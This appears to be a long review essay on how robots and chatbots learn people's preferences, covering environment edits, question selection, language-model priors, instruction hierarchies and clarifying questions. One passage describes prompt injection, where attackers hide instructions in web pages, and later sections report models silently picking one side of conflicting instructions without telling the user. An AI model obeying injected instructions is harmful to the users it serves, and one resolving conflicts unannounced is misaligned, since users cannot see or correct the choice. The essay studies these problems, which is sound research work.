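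The theory behind this method divides the error in a new environment into two parts. One part shrinks with more demonstrations, but the other doesn't, because it comes from preferences that none of the available environments could reveal. The tests used small simulated environments, rewards that were weighted sums of known features, and a demonstrator that behaved exactly as the model assumed.

That last condition matters for one of the more surprising results, which is that the learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In an open maze of this kind, the simulated person wanders at random, and the learner infers that no reachable square is better than the others. A real person who found every goal blocked would probably stop and ask what was going on. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule generally avoids such mazes, because no plan there can do much worse than the best one.

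### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

These methods involve changing the environment and then observing what the person does. Ngui and colleagues proposed in October 2026 letting people make the change themselves. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Someone who doesn't want coffee carried over the laptop moves the laptop. Since the robot's path, speed and posture stay the same, none of them can explain the edit. People can also use edits to express preferences about objects that they couldn't convey by pushing the robot, such as wanting a cup kept away from a laptop when both are on the table.

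The method, FERRET, learns from traces. A trace is a sequence that starts where a feature is strong, such as directly over the laptop, and ends where it is weak. Either the robot or an object can move during a trace. A neural network learns a score that falls along each trace.

The researchers compared four versions of the network. FERL, an earlier method, takes in the robot's state and the positions of objects. The relational model receives a description of each object in relation to the robot's hand, including its distance, its type and whether it is open or fragile. Moving the laptop left changes this description in the same way as moving the hand right. Two graph models must infer these relations from the positions and types of the objects.

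When the laptop was the only object to avoid, all four models learned the preference from robot corrections. In the harder test, an irrelevant cup sat beside the laptop, and the researchers later moved the laptop to see what each model would avoid.

| Model | From robot corrections | From edits that moved the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| FERL | Avoided the original area | Did not connect the preference to the laptop |
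| Relational | Avoided the original area | Learned something close to the true preference |
| Both graph models | Avoided the original area | Avoided too wide an area |

The graph models also marked too wide an area when they learned from edits without the cup, so the cup wasn't the only cause of the error. A robot that used these models would probably keep clear of the laptop but take needless detours.

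A third test varied what the robot was carrying. The robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but could ignore it when carrying a closed one. FERL, which has no information about the cup, learned the same rule for both. The graph models had almost no error for the closed cup, after training on an equal number of traces that showed no preference. They were better at accounting for such details than at marking the right area.

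The study shows that edits can separate two objects, but it hasn't tested whether people's edits do so. The researchers made all the traces themselves, ran each test with five random seeds, and left a user study for later. People's edits may be harder to interpret, since someone tidying a table might move the cup and the laptop together, or move the cup because it was easier to reach. The relational model also had an advantage because its designers had specified which relations it should use.

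The comparison doesn't show why the edits worked. The researchers didn't test robot corrections made after the objects had moved. If someone had pushed the arm away from the laptop once with the cup on its left and once with the cup across the table, the relational model might have learned the same thing. The benefit may therefore come largely from separating the objects, which people could do with either edits or corrections. An edit also identifies the object but, like a push, can still fit several motives.

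### What the learner has to assume

All these results assume that the person's preference stays the same while the environment changes. But a laptop on a side desk may be an old one that nobody minds risking, and then the person's behaviour there is little evidence of how they feel about risking the laptop on the table.

With perfect data, a learner could often detect such a change. In the 36-cell grid described earlier, two environments give 144 equations for 72 unknown values, so behaviour that came from two different preferences would usually fit no single reward. Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, a reward consistent with both environments may not exist, but if it does, it is unique up to a constant. But with a few noisy demonstrations, a small mismatch looks like chance, and the learner may infer a compromise between the two preferences. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy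 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that existing methods for inferring changing rewards either assume a particular pattern of change or need to know how many different rewards there are.

Identifying the reward also requires knowing how each environment works. In the example with two buttons that do nothing, suppose the learner estimates from experience that the mug ends up on the left 25.1 per cent of the time after one button and 25 per cent after the other. The estimated rank would then be 3, which would wrongly imply that the reward can be identified. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the condition to hold by a margin that grows with the possible error in the estimates.

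Knowing when something changed is just as important. Suppose the person with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 makes half of their trips with both caps and half without the cap on C, but the learner pools all the trips and doesn't know about the caps. The average shares are 0.22, 0.21 and 0.57, so the learner infers that B is worth −0.07 and C is worth 0.95, and wrongly concludes that the person slightly prefers A to B. The variation would have revealed this person's preferences if the learner had known which caps applied to each trip, but as hidden context it obscures them.

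Finally, someone has to be able to change the setting. Moving a laptop is easy, and Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that relocating objects or adding obstacles is often easy compared with getting more of a person's time. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a learner could also watch one person as their surroundings change naturally. But natural changes may not separate the factors the learner needs to tell apart, since people tend to take their laptops with them when they move.

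Constraints are harder to change than the arrangement of furniture. The most direct way to find out how much somebody wants something that a rule prevents is to lift the rule and watch what they do, but the rule may be there because the behaviour is dangerous. Ngui and colleagues solve this safety problem with extended reality, in which a virtual robot can enter risky positions without damaging anything, though people may be less careful with virtual objects than with real ones.

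## Can better questions and background knowledge resolve the ambiguity?

A learner that can't rearrange the table can still ask about it or use background knowledge about what people usually want. A simple count suggests that a few good questions could resolve much of the ambiguity.

### How few questions might be enough

As described earlier, if a person can want more of, want less of or ignore each of five features, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. For k features, there are 3ᵏ − 1. A yes-or-no question can at best halve the list, so an ideal series needs log₂(3ᵏ − 1) questions, rounded up, to identify the preference.

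| Features | Possible preferences | Ideal number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 242 | 8 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 16 |
| 20 | About 3.5 billion | 32 |

Each extra feature triples the list, but it would add only about 1.6 questions if people answered perfectly and the learner could always find a question that split the list in half. Crowding would then be a minor problem.

### Why real answers contain less

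As Hwang and colleagues note, a person's choice between two paths contains at most one bit of information, the amount provided by a reliable answer to a perfectly balanced question. Noise quickly lowers that limit. If someone picks the better path 88 per cent of the time, each answer contains at most 0.47 bits, so five features would take at least 17 answers on average, and ten would take at least 34. At 73 per cent, each answer contains at most 0.16 bits, and the minimums rise to 50 and 99.

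Indifference is also slow to establish. If two paths differ only in their distance from the apple, a person who doesn't care about the apple will pick one at random. Suppose the three attitudes to the apple start out equally likely, and people who do care never make mistakes. If a person chose the path farther from the apple five times in a row, there would still be a 3 per cent chance that they don't care about it. Most of the objects in a crowded scene may be irrelevant, so a learner could use many questions ruling them out.

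The learner also needs pairs of paths that divide the candidates evenly, and the scene may not contain any. When the laptop is right in front of the person, few paths are farther from one and nearer to the other. Real preferences also differ in strength as well as direction, and the count leaves out strength.

Many researchers therefore have the robot choose its questions by information gain, which is the amount an answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights:

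information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, measured in bits. A good question makes the first term large, because the robot can't predict the answer, and the second term small, because people with any given weights would find it easy to answer reliably.

Suppose β is 1 and the robot thinks the person is equally likely to care only about the laptop or only about their own lap, with a weight of 1 in either case:

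| How path A differs from path B | Information gain |
|---|---|
| 2 units farther from both the laptop and the person | 0 |
| 0.2 units farther from the laptop, 0.2 nearer the person | 0.007 bits |
| 2 units farther from the laptop, 2 nearer the person | 0.47 bits |

Everyone would answer the top question the same way, and the options in the middle one are so close that the answer would be almost random. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) similarly describes an ideal question as one that balances how alike the options are against how easily people can tell them apart.

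Choosing questions well reduces the number needed, but that number can still be large. In a simulation, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that a learner needed 958 random questions before its errors in predicting preferences fell to 10 per cent. Choosing questions by information gain reduced this to 563, and instead targeting questions near unresolved boundaries between better and worse outcomes reduced it to 413. Information gain can favour regions where the learner's guesses disagree only because it has little data there, and settling those disagreements may not improve its predictions elsewhere.

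Choosing questions by information gain can also frustrate people. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that this method favours options that the robot's current best estimate rates equally, whether or not they are good. People may then see little improvement in what the robot shows them, even as its estimate gets better.

### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A robot can use earlier demonstrations as a starting point for its questions. But if the person neglected a feature in those demonstrations, the robot can become confident in the wrong preference and have to use its first questions to correct the mistake. Suppose the demonstrations favour "doesn't care about the laptop" over "wants to protect it" by 1,000 to 1, when the person does want to protect it. If the person chooses the safer path 88 per cent of the time, the robot needs about 21 answers on average just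 to reach even odds.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues try to avoid this waste. The robot first sorts the features into three groups, using the test for neglected features and the language-model filter from the researchers' earlier work. It then edits its beliefs about each group before asking anything:

| Type of feature | Belief about its weight before the first question |
|---|---|
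| Demonstrated well | Keeps the estimate and the uncertainty from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | Flat, so that the demonstrations have no influence |
| Irrelevant | Close to zero |

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain will tend to show the person paths that differ on those features, even without being told to.

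To decide how close to zero the irrelevant weights start, the robot asks a language model ten times whether a feature matters. If most of the answers are no, the precision of the robot's belief (one divided by the variance) is the share of no answers times the median precision for the well-demonstrated features. If all ten answers are no, the robot is about as sure that the apple doesn't matter as it typically is about a feature the person demonstrated carefully.

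The robot can also name the feature it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on it. It then assumes that the answer depends on that feature alone.

The researchers simulated the coffee scene and a second scene in which the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and each simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited beliefs led to 13.0 per cent more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent after four questions, when people in the stove scene had neglected both their distance from the utensil and where it was pointing.

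Removing the misleading beliefs seems to have mattered more than asking about the right features. A robot that asked about the neglected features but kept its original beliefs learned more slowly. A robot that corrected only its beliefs about the distractors also learned more slowly, but it did better than the standard method.

When people had neglected only one feature, robots that asked them to focus on a single feature improved quickly and then got worse. The answers contained information about the neglected feature but none about how to balance it against the others. Because the method limits the overall size of the weights, increasing the weight on the laptop also reduced the weights on everything else. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the request as the robot's uncertainty falls, but haven't tested this.

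Twelve people then answered ten questions about simulated paths in the coffee scene for each of two tasks. The edited beliefs and the request to focus each significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount. Together, they helped more than their separate effects added together. Participants found the questions easier with the request and rated their workload at about 17 out of 100, compared with 25 without it, but they didn't significantly prefer it. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features themselves.

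The flawed demonstrations came from a simulated person rather than the participants, and the researchers told the robot what that person had neglected. The study therefore shows how much good questions help once the robot knows what the person neglected.

If the robot wrongly concludes that the person neglected the cup's height, it discards a good estimate and starts from zero. In the simulations, this put it behind a robot with the correct diagnosis until the answers had replaced the lost information. Dismissing a relevant feature as irrelevant could be worse. If the robot then asks people to focus on something else, its model treats their answers as containing no information about the dismissed feature, so no number of answers can directly restore that feature's weight.

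### Using instructions to narrow the list

A few words can eliminate more candidates than many comparisons. If a robot learns that only the laptop matters, the 242 possible preferences shrink to two, since the person must want the mug either near the laptop or far from it. Yes-or-no questions would take about seven answers to do the same, even if each answer halved the remaining candidates.

*Masked IRL*, a method developed by Hwang and colleagues, uses a language model to identify which parts of the scene are relevant to each instruction. The robot represents the scene as 19 numbers, such as the positions of its hand, the laptop and the person. The language model creates a list of labels called a relevance mask, marking each number 1 if it matters for the instruction and 0 if it doesn't.

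The learner then minimises

misfit to the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

The second term is the masking loss. During training, the program adds random noise to each number labelled 0 and measures how much the learned reward changes. For example, if the instruction is about the laptop but adding noise to the person's position changes the reward, the loss adds a penalty. λ sets the size of the penalty.

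The mask doesn't specify the direction of the preference, so the learner still has to get it from the instruction and the demonstrations. *PrefDisco* (2025) makes a similar distinction for chatbots. Two people with the same medical question may care about the same aspects of the response but weigh them differently. A single person may also normally want technical language but want plain language in an emergency.

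Instructions can be ambiguous too. If someone guides the arm around the laptop and says only "stay away", the instruction doesn't specify what to avoid. Hwang and colleagues give a language model the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask it for a clearer instruction that would explain the difference. If the demonstrated path rises well above the table and the shortest path stays low, "stay away" probably means "stay away from the table".

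In tests with six simple preferences, the language model's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time, and it usually suggested only one. With the clarified instructions, 71 per cent of the numbers the masks marked as relevant were relevant, up from 53 per cent, although the masks missed slightly more of the relevant numbers. Each test involved only one relevant feature. The comparison would also be less useful if the laptop were right in front of the person, because a path that avoided one would also avoid the other.

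The reward learned by Masked IRL picked the better of two new paths up to 15 per cent more often than rewards from earlier methods that also learned from language, and Masked IRL used up to 4.7 times less data.

The language model's masks were sometimes wrong, and how the learner used them made a large difference. A simpler version of the method replaced every number the mask labelled 0 with an actual zero. It worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's, especially with more demonstrations. If a mask wrongly deletes the laptop's position, the learner can't find out from any demonstration that the laptop matters. The masking loss only discourages the learner from using that position, so enough demonstrations can outweigh the penalty.

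On a real robot, the language model's masks reduced the reward lost to poor path choices by 45 per cent compared with the earlier method, while perfect masks reduced it by 59 per cent. Two experts gave all the demonstrations, following preferences the researchers had assigned.

### Letting people correct the inference

The learner can also state what it has inferred and let the person correct it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) apply this idea to choices between films and between responses to moral dilemmas. Their learner receives each option as 4,096 numbers produced by a language model. Twenty choices provide at most 20 bits of information, which is far too little to determine a weight for each number.

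To shorten the list, another language model generates possible reasons for choosing each option in many pairs. It then condenses these reasons into ten named dimensions, such as humour and suspense for films, or privacy and tradition for dilemmas. The learner estimates weights for only these ten.

After each choice, the program can show the person three inferences, such as "You love suspense". In one version, people keep or remove each inference. In another, they pick one of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love" for films. The learner averages these responses into a set of weights θ̄ and looks for the weights θ that minimise

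misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The middle term keeps the weights small, and the last keeps them close to what the person said. A larger μ gives the person's edits more influence relative to their choices.

In two experiments, 450 people judged dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. The table shows changes in the learner's accuracy at predicting choices it hadn't seen. The first row compares ten named dimensions with ten random ones. The other rows compare the named dimensions with and without the edits.

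| | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Keep or remove inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Pick one of five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most after only a few choices, when the learner had little other information. However, the researchers chose λ and μ for this comparison after collecting the data, tuning them on different participants from the ones they tested. The value of μ in the live experiment was too high, which gave the edits too much influence.

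Random dimensions are also a weak comparison. A standard statistical method that finds the ten directions in which the options vary most, using no information about people's reasons, predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions. The named dimensions did better only on dilemmas. For films, the main benefit of using a language model may be that people can read the dimensions.

A person's approval of a summary of their preferences is weak evidence that a learner has understood them. When people could keep or remove inferences about their taste in films, they clearly preferred the resulting summaries, even though their edits hadn't made the predictions more accurate.

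An accurate description of a user's tastes would be useful because a developer can put it straight into a chatbot's prompt. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a chatbot's responses would beat its ordinary ones 68 per cent of the time if it were told about the user's tastes. The estimate is for simulated users whose tastes the researchers already knew, and a taste for links accounted for much of the gain.

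### What people let pass

People also provide information when they don't intervene. Suppose the mug passes close to the apple, then the bowl, and the person pushes the arm only when it nears the laptop. If someone who wanted to protect the apple would have pushed 80 per cent of the time, not pushing makes that motive five times less likely relative to one that gave no reason to push. The robot gets this evidence without asking a question. But if the person was watching only half the time, not pushing makes the motive only 1.7 times less likely.

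Wang and Fitzgerald compared the steady-decline account described earlier with one in which the robot's behaviour seems to improve and then gets worse until the person steps in. The steady-decline account predicted the moment of intervention better, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds compared with 1.1. It worked best when the learner compared only neighbouring moments, which suggests that a push gives more information about what has just changed than about everything the robot did earlier.

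The order of events mattered too. When the researchers shuffled the learned scores from before each push, predictions of the push's timing got worse for five of the six models they tested.

As described earlier, adding timing didn't significantly improve the inference about where the robot should have been going. So timing may be more useful for predicting when a robot is about to annoy someone than for explaining why. Testing whether silence can rule out motives would require a scene with several objects, such as an apple, a bowl and a laptop.

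### Do typical preferences fail unusual people?

Background knowledge describes what people usually want, so it may mislead a learner about someone unusual. The language model in *Asking Smarter Questions* judges whether a feature is something "a typical human would consider necessary for this task", and it is instructed to answer no when in doubt. If someone never wants a mug carried over food, the robot would already have dismissed the bowl as unnecessary.

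A robot that starts out sceptical can still learn from a person's answers. Suppose this person chooses the path farther from the bowl 88 per cent of the time, while a typical person chooses at random. If the robot starts with a 10 per cent chance that the bowl matters, it needs about 7 answers on average to reach even odds. If it starts from 1 per cent, it needs about 14. If it starts from zero, no number of answers will raise the chance.

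This assumes that the robot asks about the bowl, which it probably won't. At 1 per cent, a question about the bowl provides only 0.005 bits. If the robot thought it equally likely that the person did or didn't care about some other feature, a similar question about that feature would provide 0.13 bits. A robot that maximises information will therefore ask about the other feature first, so a mistaken belief also makes the robot less likely to ask the questions that would correct it.

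Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, provide the most direct evidence on how well a language model guesses people's trade-offs. They asked a model to estimate trade-offs such as how much people would pay to save an hour of travel. They then turned the estimates into starting beliefs about weights and tested them on seven sets of survey and travel data. The table shows how often each learner predicted a person's choice before seeing any of that person's choices.

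| Choices | No prior knowledge | Model told only the task | Model also told about the person | Learned from other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26% | 56% | 63% | 70% |
| London trips | 22% | 47% | 62% | 78% |
| Cars, US | 34% | 57% | 52% | 64% |
| Cars, China | 36% | 45% | 44% | 50% |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 49% | 56% | 54% | 66% |
| Beer, US | 35% | 41% | 48% | 54% |
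| Credit cards | 51% | 66% | 63% | 75% |

Typical preferences were clearly better than none, though the gain looks inflated for the two travel datasets, where the learner without prior knowledge did worse than chance. Adding personal details such as age and income slightly lowered accuracy in four of the seven cases. These details helped most with London trips, where they included practical facts such as whether the person had a driving licence. Most of the benefit came from the model's knowledge of the task, so the model did supply mainly typical preferences.

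The two car surveys used the same questions in different countries, which makes them a useful test of the objection. For American buyers, the model's guesses improved the learner's probabilities for each choice. For Chinese buyers, the model picked the right car more often than a learner with no prior knowledge, but its probabilities were worse because it assigned too much probability to its wrong picks.

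The model was generally overconfident. When the researchers asked it for a plausible range for each trade-off in the Swiss data, they had to widen the ranges about 16 times before the learner could learn from people's choices at a reasonable speed. With a bell-shaped belief, the evidence needed to shift an estimate grows with the square of this factor, so using the model's original ranges would make a person's own choices count for about 1/256 as much. Arcanjo and colleagues instead used the model's estimates with a fixed, wide margin of uncertainty. With that margin, a learner with no prior knowledge caught up in accuracy after a single choice on three datasets. Wide beliefs help typical people less but also harm unusual people less.

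For chatbots, most of the possible improvement comes from knowing the individual user, not just what users typically prefer. When Fradkin and colleagues simulated choosing among ten models' responses, knowledge of the individual accounted for 69 per cent of the total improvement, and choosing for the average user accounted for the rest.

A learner can also use background knowledge about which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) learned such patterns from complete lists of simulated users' preferences. Their system then asked each new user about five of 15 possible preferences and predicted the rest. Its responses matched users' preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a system that learned to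 ask questions by trial and error.

This reduces the problem, because a user's answers can move the system away from the average user's preferences. But someone who wants detail and hates examples still doesn't fit the pattern. The researchers made their test harder by removing some of the most common preferences, but they also removed any that fewer than three users held. The test therefore provides little evidence about people with rare preferences, for whom the objection matters most.

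The objection applies less to Masked IRL, because its language model works from what the particular person said. Hwang and colleagues also drew their simulated preferences from the full list of 242, which includes wanting the coffee close to the laptop. The results therefore include people with unusual wishes, as long as they state those wishes and the five features cover them.

The other studies leave this question open. Merker and colleagues told all their participants to want the same four things. Wang and Fitzgerald found that their best models worked about as well for people who weren't in the training data, but everyone was supervising the same kind of task with a goal set by the researchers. The result suggests that people intervene in similar ways, but it isn't evidence that they want similar things. In *From Weights to Words*, the ten named dimensions captured only about 15 per cent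 of the variation between options, so someone who chooses films for the soundtrack could correct every inference on the screen and still have no way to express that preference.

One safeguard is to show people the features the learner has dismissed, such as the apple, the bowl, the fork and the marker, and ask whether any of them matter. A single question could then cover several features that a learner choosing questions by information gain would never ask about individually. None of these studies tested whether people would notice that something they care about was on that list or missing from the screen.

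## When instructions conflict, should the system rank them or ask?

A machine that has learned which features matter to people may still receive conflicting instructions. It can rank the instructions and follow the highest, or it can ask for clarification. The better choice depends on the kind of conflict, because a ranking determines whose instruction takes priority but the machine may need to ask to find out what that person meant.

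### Three kinds of conflict

Some instructions can't all be followed at once. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

Other instructions seem to trade off but can be met together. If someone asks for an email of 150 to 200 words and adds that it must be brief, 150 words may satisfy both, depending on what they mean by "brief".

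Instructions can also come from sources with different authority. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer sets up a chatbot as a maths tutor and tells it not to give away answers. A student then asks for just the answer to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. Both instructions are clear, and the chatbot only has to put the developer's ahead of the student's because the developer has more authority.

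### The case for ranking

OpenAI trains its models to prioritize instructions in a fixed order, with system messages first, then developers, users, and the output of tools such as web searches. The tutor should therefore help the student factor the equation without revealing that x is −1. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues, who ranked instructions by the type of message they arrived in and trained models to obey the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

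Ranking instructions lets an agent work overnight without interrupting the user. It also protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The model should ignore these instructions. Asking the user about each one would waste time, and the user might approve it.

Without a ranking, the order of the sentences can affect whose instruction a model follows. A study by He and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting constraints. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found the reverse: models followed the first of two conflicting lines in a message 72 to 95 per cent of the time. The two studies used different tasks and models.

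Models have to learn to follow a ranking of instructions before it can help. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts, such as a high-ranked message that allowed only "yes" or "no" and a lower-ranked one written to get a different answer. Its score on a test of conflicts between developers and users rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Its score on conflicts between system messages and developers stayed at 0.86, and its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

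Other models are less reliable. Laddha and colleagues put a policy first in the system message, where it should have had the most authority, but every Qwen model they tested followed later lines instead in most conflicts. In tasks that involved using tools or writing files, the policy was followed less often when it was in the system message than when the same text came first in a labelled user message.

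### Ranking with up to twelve levels

Four or five levels may be too few. Zhang and colleagues point out that a group chat can have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, all of whom a standard hierarchy treats as "the user". They propose giving each instruction a numerical priority. The software around the model would assign these priorities using rules set by a developer.

ManyIH-Bench has 853 tasks, with instructions ranked on up to 12 levels. In one task, the model has to write a short program that calculates hexagonal numbers. The first-ranked instruction requires an MIT licence notice, the second requires an Apache licence notice, and the tenth forbids any licence notice. Nine more instructions cover matters such as quotation marks and the length of variable names. The model passes only if the program works and follows every instruction that no higher-ranked one overrides.

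| Model | All tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% | 51.3% |

Newer models did no better on the coding tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 53.9 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 52.5 per cent and Claude Opus 5 50.4 per cent.

The overall scores make ranking look harder than it is. Gemini's two scores imply that it passed only about 26 per cent of the other tasks, which had an average of 12.8 instructions in force. A model that ranked everything correctly but followed each instruction only 90 per cent of the time would also pass about 26 per cent, because small failure rates compound even when the instructions don't conflict.

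The coding tasks isolate ranking better. Zhang and colleagues made three versions, each with six instructions in force:

| Levels | Instructions in total | Average number of conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 9.8 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons between one version and the next. The drop between the easiest and hardest versions ranged from 6.8 percentage points for a small Qwen model to 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So working out which instructions are in force is itself difficult. But the numbers of levels, conflicts and overridden instructions all increased together, so the experiment can't show whether extra levels would matter if the number of conflicts stayed the same.

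More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, which passed 15.5 per cent of the coding tasks with reasoning turned off and 60.9 per cent at the highest setting. Models were also sensitive to details that should make no difference. When the priority numbers changed slightly but their order stayed the same, between 4 and 17 per cent of each model's results switched between pass and fail, though some of those switches may be ordinary variation between runs.

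### What a ranking leaves open

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines the purpose of a hierarchy as determining which instruction prevails. A model that followed its ranking perfectly might still misinterpret the prevailing instruction. If the student works out that x is −1 and asks whether that's right, the developer's rule against giving away answers still outranks the student's request, but the ranking doesn't show whether confirming a correct answer counts as giving it away.

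Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 of their automatic checks and found 19 that were wrong or unclear. In seven cases, the instruction itself was partly ambiguous. One told an agent to "always deliver tool calls using XML tags". A person would accept a response that used no tools, but the automatic checks for such instructions often required at least one tool call. Giving the instruction a higher priority wouldn't settle which reading was right.

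Ranking by source also fails when both instructions come from the same person. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) describes users who give a standing instruction and later make a request that conflicts with it. They may have changed their minds or forgotten the earlier instruction, and always following the latest instruction would treat both cases alike. Ranking by source also doesn't help when colleagues of equal rank disagree, and combining their wishes raises the problems of pooled preferences described earlier.

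### Models often notice a conflict without mentioning it

Asking works only if the system detects the conflict and then reports it. He et al. tested both abilities. They wrote 100 requests for texts such as emails, stories and travel plans, and GPT-4o added six kinds of constraint to each, covering content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that contradicted these. Two people corrected the results and a third reviewed them. They rewrote pairs such as "150–200 words" and "brief", so the test covers clear contradictions but not apparent trade-offs.

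When asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 per cent. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the real conflicts and raises few false alarms. Random guessing would score about 49 per cent. Models were better at spotting two clashing lengths than a clash between different kinds of constraint, such as a required phrase and a required style.

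The models behaved differently when they received only the request. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o responded without mentioning them 97.5 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models in this test, told the user about the conflict in 45 per cent of cases. That 45 per cent comprises 36 per cent in which it asked for clarification and 9 per cent in which it explained the conflict and chose a solution itself.

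Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, found a similar gap in five small and medium-sized models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They told each model to be two opposing characters at once, such as a risk-taker and a cautious person, and gave neither priority. The models mentioned the conflict in 96 per cent of responses when asked whether the two characters were compatible, but in only half when given an ordinary task, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on a horse race.

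Many of those responses took a side. Overall, 45 per cent followed one character and dropped the other, and 30 per cent were compromises, about a third of which still leaned one way. When the characters were a buyer and a seller, the models favoured the buyer. A user would have no reason to suspect that the model had made this choice for them.

Conflicts that develop over a conversation are harder to notice. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports that models often miss that a new request conflicts with an earlier one. For example, someone who wanted a family-friendly plan might later ask for activities that don't suit children.

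None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may report conflicts more readily. The models they did test could detect most of the conflicts but reported fewer of them, which suggests that the problem lies partly in what developers train models to do.

### When is a question worth asking?

A simple rule is to ask when

chance of guessing wrong × cost of the error > cost of the question

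Suppose answering a question takes a person 10 seconds. The table also measures errors in seconds, counting a ruined laptop as ten hours' work.

| Uncertainty | Chance of guessing wrong | Cost of the error | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the email have five sentences or ten? | 50% | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | Yes |
| Is 150 words brief enough? | 10% | 30 seconds | 3 seconds | No |
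| May the mug pass over the laptop? | 1% | 36,000 seconds | 360 seconds | Yes |

The robot should ask about the laptop even though it is 99 per cent sure, while the chatbot should write the email even though it is only 90 per cent sure. A system that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level can't make both choices.

The rule is a special case of one from decision theory, which *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models. The model works out how good its best action would be after each possible answer, averages these values, and subtracts the value of acting now. It asks the question only if the difference outweighs the burden of asking. The difference equals the chance of guessing wrong times the harm from the error if an answer is sure to settle the matter, and it is zero if every possible answer would lead to the same action. In tests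 on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Answers aren't always right. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyses an agent that acts on whatever the user replies. If the reply is wrong with probability ε, asking pays when

(chance of guessing wrong − ε) × cost of the error > cost of the question

If people gave the wrong answer about the email's length 20 per cent of the time, asking would save only 9 seconds and would no longer be worth the 10 seconds it takes.

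The number of possible motives also affects whether the system should ask. With two equally likely motives, a guess is wrong half the time and one yes-or-no question identifies the right one, so asking is better if an error is more than twice as bad as having to ask a question. With ten, a guess is wrong 90 per cent of the time, but finding the right motive takes 3.4 questions on average, so asking is better only if an error is more than about 3.8 times as bad as having to ask a question.

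A machine that looks only one question ahead, as Dong and colleagues' method does, may give up on asking too soon. If ten motives are equally likely, any single yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess only from 10 to 20 per cent, so the first question seems worthwhile only if an error is more than ten times as bad as asking a question. Listing all ten motives in one multiple-choice question avoids this problem, as long as the person is willing to read the list.

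Needless questions add to the user's work. He and colleagues wrote a prompt telling models to check for conflicts and ask about them. When a request contained one conflict, the prompt raised the rate at which GPT-4o asked from 1 to 96 per cent, but the model also asked about 40 per cent of requests that had no conflict. With the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked 84 per cent of the time when there was one conflict and 22 per cent when there was none.

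Suppose that one request in 20 contains a conflict and that a guess made without asking the user is wrong half the time. Over 100 requests, GPT-4o would output about 43 questions and prevent 2.4 wrong guesses. The prompt would then be worth using only if a wrong guess were at least about 18 times as bad for the user as a question.

### People differ in how much they mind

How much a question disrupts someone also depends on who they are and when the machine asks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that people need time to recover from a badly timed interruption. If a question takes someone a minute instead of 10 seconds, the robot should still ask about the laptop, but the chatbot should guess how many sentences the email needs.

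In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to take these differences into account. They made precise requests vague and simulated users who knew the original details. The users had 20 preferences about how the model interacted with them, such as wanting no questions or wanting them only at the start. The model earned points for completing the task and respecting the user's preference, plus a small bonus if every question was easy. It lost 0.1 points for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that would make them do extra work, such as reading through code.

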